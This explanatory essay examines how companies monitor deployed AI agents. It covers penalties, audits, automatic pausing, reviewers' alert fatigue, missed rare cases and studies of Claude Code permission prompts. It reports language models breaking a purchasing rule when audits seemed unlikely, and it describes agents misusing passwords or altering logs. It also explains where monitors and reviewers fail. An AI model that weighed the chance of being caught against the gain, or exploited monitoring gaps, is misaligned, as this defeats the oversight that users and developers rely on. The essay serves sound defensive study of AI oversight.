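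Reviews can prevent more misconduct than they catch if the risk of punishment deters people. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled an offender who compares the gain from a crime with the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. When reviewers choose flags at random in the worked example, they investigate 0.45% of harmful actions. At that rate, a penalty would have to exceed 220 times the gain to deter such an offender.

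It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents don't value money or freedom by default, so fines and imprisonment may mean nothing to them. It also warns against designing agents to value either, because an agent with its own money to protect could have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

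A developer can penalise misconduct during training instead. The penalty changes the model so that the misconduct becomes less likely, even if the model never thinks about the risk of getting caught. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another to decide which answers to audit. Adjusting both models' rewards during training cut false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%.

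Agarwal and colleagues also found that stronger penalties can undermine auditing. As the audited model improves, the auditing model finds fewer errors, and auditing stops being worth the effort. If 1 in 10 million actions contained an error and the auditor picked actions at random, one catch would have to be worth the effort of more than 10 million audits. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, found instead that a higher penalty can only help an auditor. Their model concerns people who may lie to obtain benefits or loans, and its auditor commits to a policy in advance, which probably explains the different result. A company that wants to deter misconduct should therefore commit to a number of reviews and keep to it even when recent reviews have found little.

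Deployed agents might also respond to what their instructions say about enforcement. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants. The law required them to choose a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten models always obeyed. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still always complied. Okamoto, Erol and Erol compare this to a study of day-care centres where parents picked up their children late more often after a fine was introduced, because they treated the fine as a price.

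News of enforcement had the opposite effect on some models. Under a softer wording of the rule, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that in a game about contributing to a shared fund, the option to punish others slightly lowered AI agents' final contributions, whereas it had raised human players' by about 12 tokens.

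These tests used simple choices in simulations, and the company would have paid the fine in the purchasing test. The results don't show whether a deployed agent would give up a harmful plan because someone might review it, but they suggest that telling agents exactly how few alerts reviewers investigate could backfire.

### What one case reveals about other copies

Investigating an agent can also prevent misconduct by other agents that run on the same model. A developer can recreate the situation in which one copy misbehaved, test how often other copies do the same, and correct the model or its instructions. In the worked example, reviewers who choose alerts at random reach 45 harmful actions, and investigating those might therefore prevent many more.

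How much more depends on how many causes the misconduct has. If the 10,000 harmful actions a day came from 20 equally common causes, a random 45 would include examples of about 18 of them. If every action had its own cause, the reviewers would learn about only 45. A cause that produced one harmful action a day would take an average of about 220 days to appear among the investigated cases. (Grouping flags by cause, as described earlier, can save reviewers from investigating the same problem repeatedly.)

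OpenAI has acted on a whole model after incidents involving individual agents. The company says it paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks and rebuilt its safety system. It also turned the observed failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in use.

However, copies of a model can behave very differently when their instructions, tools or memories differ. Adding one piece of news to Grok's prompt raised its compliance in the purchasing test from 8% to 92%. In AISI's tests, some agents found instructions that an earlier agent had posted online. Copies that never saw the post couldn't have used them. If the coding agent with the February bug misuses a password, a developer may learn a lot about copies that also have to search for their credentials, but little about copies that write marketing emails. The developer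 should test the other settings before assuming they are dangerous or safe.

### Responding without an investigation

A company can automatically block an action, pause the agent or shut it down without waiting for a reviewer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system in which certain actions trigger an audit by a language model. The model reads the agent's task and recent records, then classifies the behaviour as benign, suspicious or malicious. If it flags the agent, the system blocks the pending action, ends the agent's run and saves the evidence.

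This saves reviewers' time, but false positives then disrupt users' work. If the company in the worked example paused an agent for ten minutes after every flag, its 100 million false flags a day would lose users nearly 17 million hours of agents' work. If each pause cost a user $1 (an invented figure), the total would be $100 million a day, or about ten cents per agent. Ending an agent's run could cost much more, because the user might lose hours of unfinished work. If that cost $5 for each of the 95 million innocent agents flagged in a day, the total would be $475 million.

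Pausing agents on the first monitor's flags would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about $11,000 of harm for each harmful action it stopped. But the company may pause too readily because it doesn't bear most of the cost. Pausing agents only after further screening would be much cheaper for users:

| When the company pauses an agent | False pauses a day | Harmful actions flagged | Cost to users for each harmful action flagged |
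|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor's flag | 100 million | 9,000 | $11,000 |
| After two stages | 1 million | 8,100 | $123 |
| After three stages | 10,000 | 7,290 | $1.40 |

These figures assume that the stages' errors are independent. If 1% of the original false flags got past every stage, the cost in the last row would be about $140. Later stages also take time, and an agent could finish deleting a database before they are done. It would be sensible to briefly hold irreversible actions after the first flag, but end an agent's run only after further checks. *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar distinction at Facebook, whose systems could automatically remove posts they rated as almost certain to break the rules, and sent less certain cases to people.

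The company also has to decide how paused agents restart. If every agent had to wait for a human reviewer, the 10,000 reviewers could release only 500,000 agents a day, and nearly all the others would never restart. Agents could restart automatically after a delay, but a harmful agent might then continue what it was doing. If users made the decision, they would need about 830,000 hours a day at 30 seconds per flag, and some of them may have requested the misconduct.

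Automatic responses can also turn a monitoring error into a widespread outage. If a model update raised the false-positive rate fifteenfold, as in the worst case that Shire and Kim measured, the company would pause 78% of its innocent agents at least once that day. A cap on automatic pauses would limit the outage, but once the company reached the cap, it would also stop automatically pausing agents that were doing harm.

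## How false alarms change reviewers' judgement

A reviewer who investigates an alert can still reach the wrong verdict. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a correct alert to the company's agents and let the evaluation continue. False alarms can make such mistakes more common, because reviewers may stop reading alerts carefully, overlook the harmful step in a long trajectory, or change their idea of what counts as misconduct. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

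### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and response after many false or repeated alerts. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs or reminds them that a patient is due for a test. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides are correct, because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks.

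One possible explanation is probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be real. After good screening in the worked example, 42% of alerts are real. A reviewer who took a random 42% of alerts seriously would catch only 42% of the real cases, or about 3,100 of the 7,290 that reach reviewers. Without screening, the same reviewer would take one alert in 11,000 seriously and catch almost none of the real cases. Reviewers who can partly tell real alerts from false ones at a quick look will do better.

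Ancker and colleagues tested two other explanations for fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded with information, or they might become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. The researchers used the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, covering 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and 2013. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

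Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

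The study found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six newly introduced reminders had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to settle the question, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The comparison between clinicians is also observational. The researchers couldn't check a million alerts by hand, so they used repetition as a sign that an alert was uninformative.

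If the same pattern holds for people who review AI agents, removing repeated alerts could help more than reducing each reviewer's caseload. For example, when the coding agent with the February bug opens its configuration file five times, the reviewer should get one alert that lists all five.

Other hospital evidence is consistent with this but weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

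Asking people how tired they are of alerts can be misleading. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff said useless alerts caused them no fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A survey could therefore miss the teams where the problem is worst. Surveys from companies that sell alert-handling software deserve extra caution, since those companies benefit if fatigue looks severe.

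### Overlooking rare cases

Even people who are trying to find something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

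The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The average increase in their threshold for reporting was large, about 1.8 standard deviations. That is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results.

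Some misses happen because the searcher never looks at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eye movements of 32 people searching for two letters that each appeared in 10% of the displays. They missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of these misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but didn't report it. A reviewer might likewise skip the step where the coding agent connected to the live customer database, or read that step and assume the database was a practice one.

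Inattention and haste also contribute to missed targets. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if they have the chance. This is a reason to let reviewers easily reopen an alert they have just dismissed.

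A reviewer's judgement depends on how rare real cases are among the alerts, not among all actions. At 42% precision, real cases are common. But if 1% of the original false flags get through every screening stage, precision falls to 0.7%, close to the level at which Wolfe and colleagues' searchers missed 30% of targets. Reviewers can also miss a rare kind of misconduct when average precision is high. The game's players became worse at finding the specific items that seldom appeared, so a reviewer who sees stolen passwords every day might still miss an agent that alters its logs.

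These experiments used pictures that people could search in seconds. A reviewer who has ten minutes to read a written record may miss fewer cases, or more if the record is long, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### Widening the idea of misconduct

When violations become rare, people can also start to see ones that aren't there. In the last of seven studies in Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first a third were unethical, a third ambiguous and a third ethical. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals then fell in steps to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. The other students, whose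 mix of proposals stayed the same, didn't change their standard.

Levari and colleagues found the same drift when people judged whether dots were blue or purple. It persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. Telling reviewers to keep the same standard may therefore not work.

Suppose a company fixes the most serious misconduct by its agents. Reviewers might then begin to confirm alerts about coding agents that search for passwords, even though they dismissed identical alerts a year earlier. The count of confirmed misconduct would then fall by less than the misconduct itself. If the company trained its monitor on the reviewers' verdicts, the monitor would learn their stricter standard and raise more flags. A company may have good reasons to become stricter as its agents improve, but it should do so deliberately.

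When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them in some experiments and report too many in others. The difference may depend on whether people learn if their answers were right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of the displays contained a target. The 106 people who received feedback after every search missed a larger share of targets when they were rarer. The 98 people without feedback raised more false alarms when targets were rarer, with no reliable change in misses. A large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, found that rarity made people more reluctant to report disease only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the effect was slightly reversed, but the reversal was not statistically significant.

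Caruso and colleagues also found that rarity had a larger effect in experiments that gave feedback after every search. They suggest that feedback teaches people how rare the targets are, while people without feedback may take their long run of negative answers as a sign that they are missing something.

Most reviewers of AI agents probably don't learn whether an alert they dismissed was real, which would make them more like the people without feedback. When nearly all alerts are false, a company that tried to help by confirming each correct dismissal would mostly remind reviewers that alerts are false, so they might miss more real cases.

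### How often people stop a dangerous agent

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue" in its account of how it built auto mode, reporting that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would become the default.

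A high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. If one command in 10 million were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve all the others, and a 97% approval rate would mean users refused far too many. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a task. This suggests they read plans more closely than commands, although they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something different.

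To measure attention, someone has to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

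The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same. Some of that fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them.

With more than 1,000 testers, chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. It is less clear how well the result applies elsewhere. The testers had no code of their own to protect, and approving a prompt was the quickest way to continue. A professional reviewer whose whole job is to investigate alerts would probably catch more than 13.6%. The study also compared only the dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. (Anthropic had earlier put that rate at 0.4%.)

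Anthropic has an interest in the result because it designed the study, sells Claude Code and used the findings to justify changing the product. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attackers' hidden instructions.

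Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The flagged sessions may also be atypical.

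Permission prompts that appear too often can fail to protect users, because people find ways to avoid them, as the hospital staff did when they disabled their alarms. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

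### From real cases to confirmed cases

The limits on finding misconduct combine in one formula:

confirmed cases = real cases × sensitivity × investigated fraction × *r*,

where *r* is the probability that a reviewer who investigates a real case recognises it. Sensitivity here covers the first monitor and every later screening stage. The formula assumes that reviewers choose alerts at random. If they rank alerts, the third factor should be the share of real alerts that they investigate.

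Nobody has measured *r* for professional reviewers of AI agents. As an illustration, the table below borrows it from the visual searches with the closest match in rarity: 27% for the rarest items in the baggage game, and 70% and 93% from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. It also assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alerts they investigate, which is close to the false-alarm rate in one of Becker and colleagues' experiments. As before, the worked example has 10,000 reviewers who can each investigate 50 alerts a day:

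| | Precision of alerts | Real cases investigated | Assumed *r* | Real cases confirmed | False alerts wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.009% | 45 | 27% | 12 | 5,000 |
| Screening, shared errors | 0.7% | 3,600 | 70% | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Screening, independent errors | 42% | 7,290 | 93% | 6,800 | 100 |

Better screening sends more real cases to the reviewers, and the reviewers recognise a larger share of them. Going from no screening to good screening increases the number of real cases investigated about 160-fold and the number confirmed more than 500-fold.

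The last column shows that the base-rate problem also affects the reviewers' verdicts. With shared errors, two out of three confirmed cases would be innocent. A company that punished users or retrained models based on these verdicts would often be acting on a mistake.

Because the factors multiply, the smallest one has the most room for improvement. If reviewers in the last row recognised only 13.6% of real cases, as Anthropic's testers did, they would confirm about 990 instead of 6,800. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help, because the current ones already investigate every alert. The company would have to discover that *r* was low and then improve it.

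### Planting test cases

A company can measure *r* by mixing known cases of misconduct into the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise. Airports already do something similar. Becker and colleagues describe software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies screeners who spot one that it was a test. US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

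With 1,000 planted cases, a company could estimate an *r* of 70% to within about three percentage points. The planted cases would add about 6% to the day's 17,290 alerts under good screening in the worked example. The estimate would be too high if the planted cases were more obvious than real ones, or if reviewers learned to recognise them as tests.

Planted cases can also make searchers more alert. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 people search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with planted targets and feedback raised the share of ordinary targets people found, without significantly increasing false alarms. Becker and colleagues concluded from a later experiment that planted targets help by making people expect targets more often. The feedback doesn't seem to be the main cause.

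However, in a second experiment, in which 160 people searched for two different letters, planting only one of the letters didn't help people find the other. Planted cases of agents stealing passwords might therefore not help a reviewer notice an agent misleading its user. The company would need to plant examples of each kind of misconduct, which it can't do for kinds that nobody has thought of.

Planting enough cases to change reviewers' expectations could also reduce the number of real cases a team finds. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted cases raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68% to 76%, but they made up a quarter of the displays. If a team with a full queue gave up a quarter of its reviews for the same improvement, it would find about 17% fewer real cases. A team with spare time wouldn't have this problem. For most overloaded teams, it would make sense to plant just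 enough cases to measure *r*.

Other experiments were less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people detect more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

A company can also use test cases to check whether reviewers' standards have drifted. It could give reviewers some ambiguous alerts from a year ago, without saying that they are old, and compare the new verdicts with the original ones. If reviewers now confirm many alerts that they used to dismiss, either their standard has widened or the company's rules have changed.

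### Second readers and shorter sessions

A second reviewer who checks every dismissed alert could catch many of the cases the first one missed. If each reviewer recognises 70% of real cases and their errors are independent, together they will recognise 91%. But when most alerts are false, the first reviewer dismisses nearly all of them, so the second check almost doubles the work. Real cases are also rarer among the dismissed alerts. In the worked example with shared screening errors, only about 0.2% of the dismissed alerts would be real, compared with 0.7% of the alerts the first reviewer saw.

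Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent of the classifier's, as Anthropic's study of auto mode illustrates. Testers refused 137 (about 15%) of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that it allowed. The second rate is uncertain because it is based on only six refusals, but testers seem to have been worst at catching the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve each command would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

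Becker and colleagues cite two visual search studies, only one of which found that having two people search reduced the effect of rarity. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test images into breast screening gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen. For AI agents, a second reviewer may be most useful for a small group of alerts about severe or irreversible harm.

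The case for rotating reviewers is more indirect. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that shorter sessions might help, especially if wandering attention is a major cause of misses. But reviewers who move between queues could carry bad habits with them. *How one block of trials influences the next* found that after people viewed images in which disease was rare and received feedback, they remained more reluctant to report disease in the next set. A reviewer who has spent the morning dismissing false alarms about file access might therefore be too quick to dismiss alerts about payments in the afternoon.

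### Giving reviewers better evidence

Making people slow down or search more thoroughly has helped surprisingly little. According to Becker and colleagues, searchers still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when researchers delayed their responses or used eye tracking to show them which areas they hadn't looked at. Forcing reviewers to keep each alert open for five minutes might therefore take up their time without improving their judgement.

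Changing the question people are asked has worked better, but only partly. In one experiment, people picked the object that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the effect of rarity disappeared. When other researchers had people also decide whether the object they chose was a target, the effect returned. A reviewer could start by marking the most suspicious step in a trajectory. This would make the step harder to overlook, but the reviewer could still be too reluctant to call it misconduct.

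The most promising improvement is probably to give reviewers the facts they need to judge each alert. For the coding agent, an alert could show what the programmer asked for, which database the password opens and whether the agent changed anything there. A reviewer could then settle the alert in seconds and would be less likely to dismiss a real case out of habit. In the hospital research that Ancker and colleagues cite, removing irrelevant drug alerts only modestly reduced the share that pharmacists overrode, from 93% to 86%.
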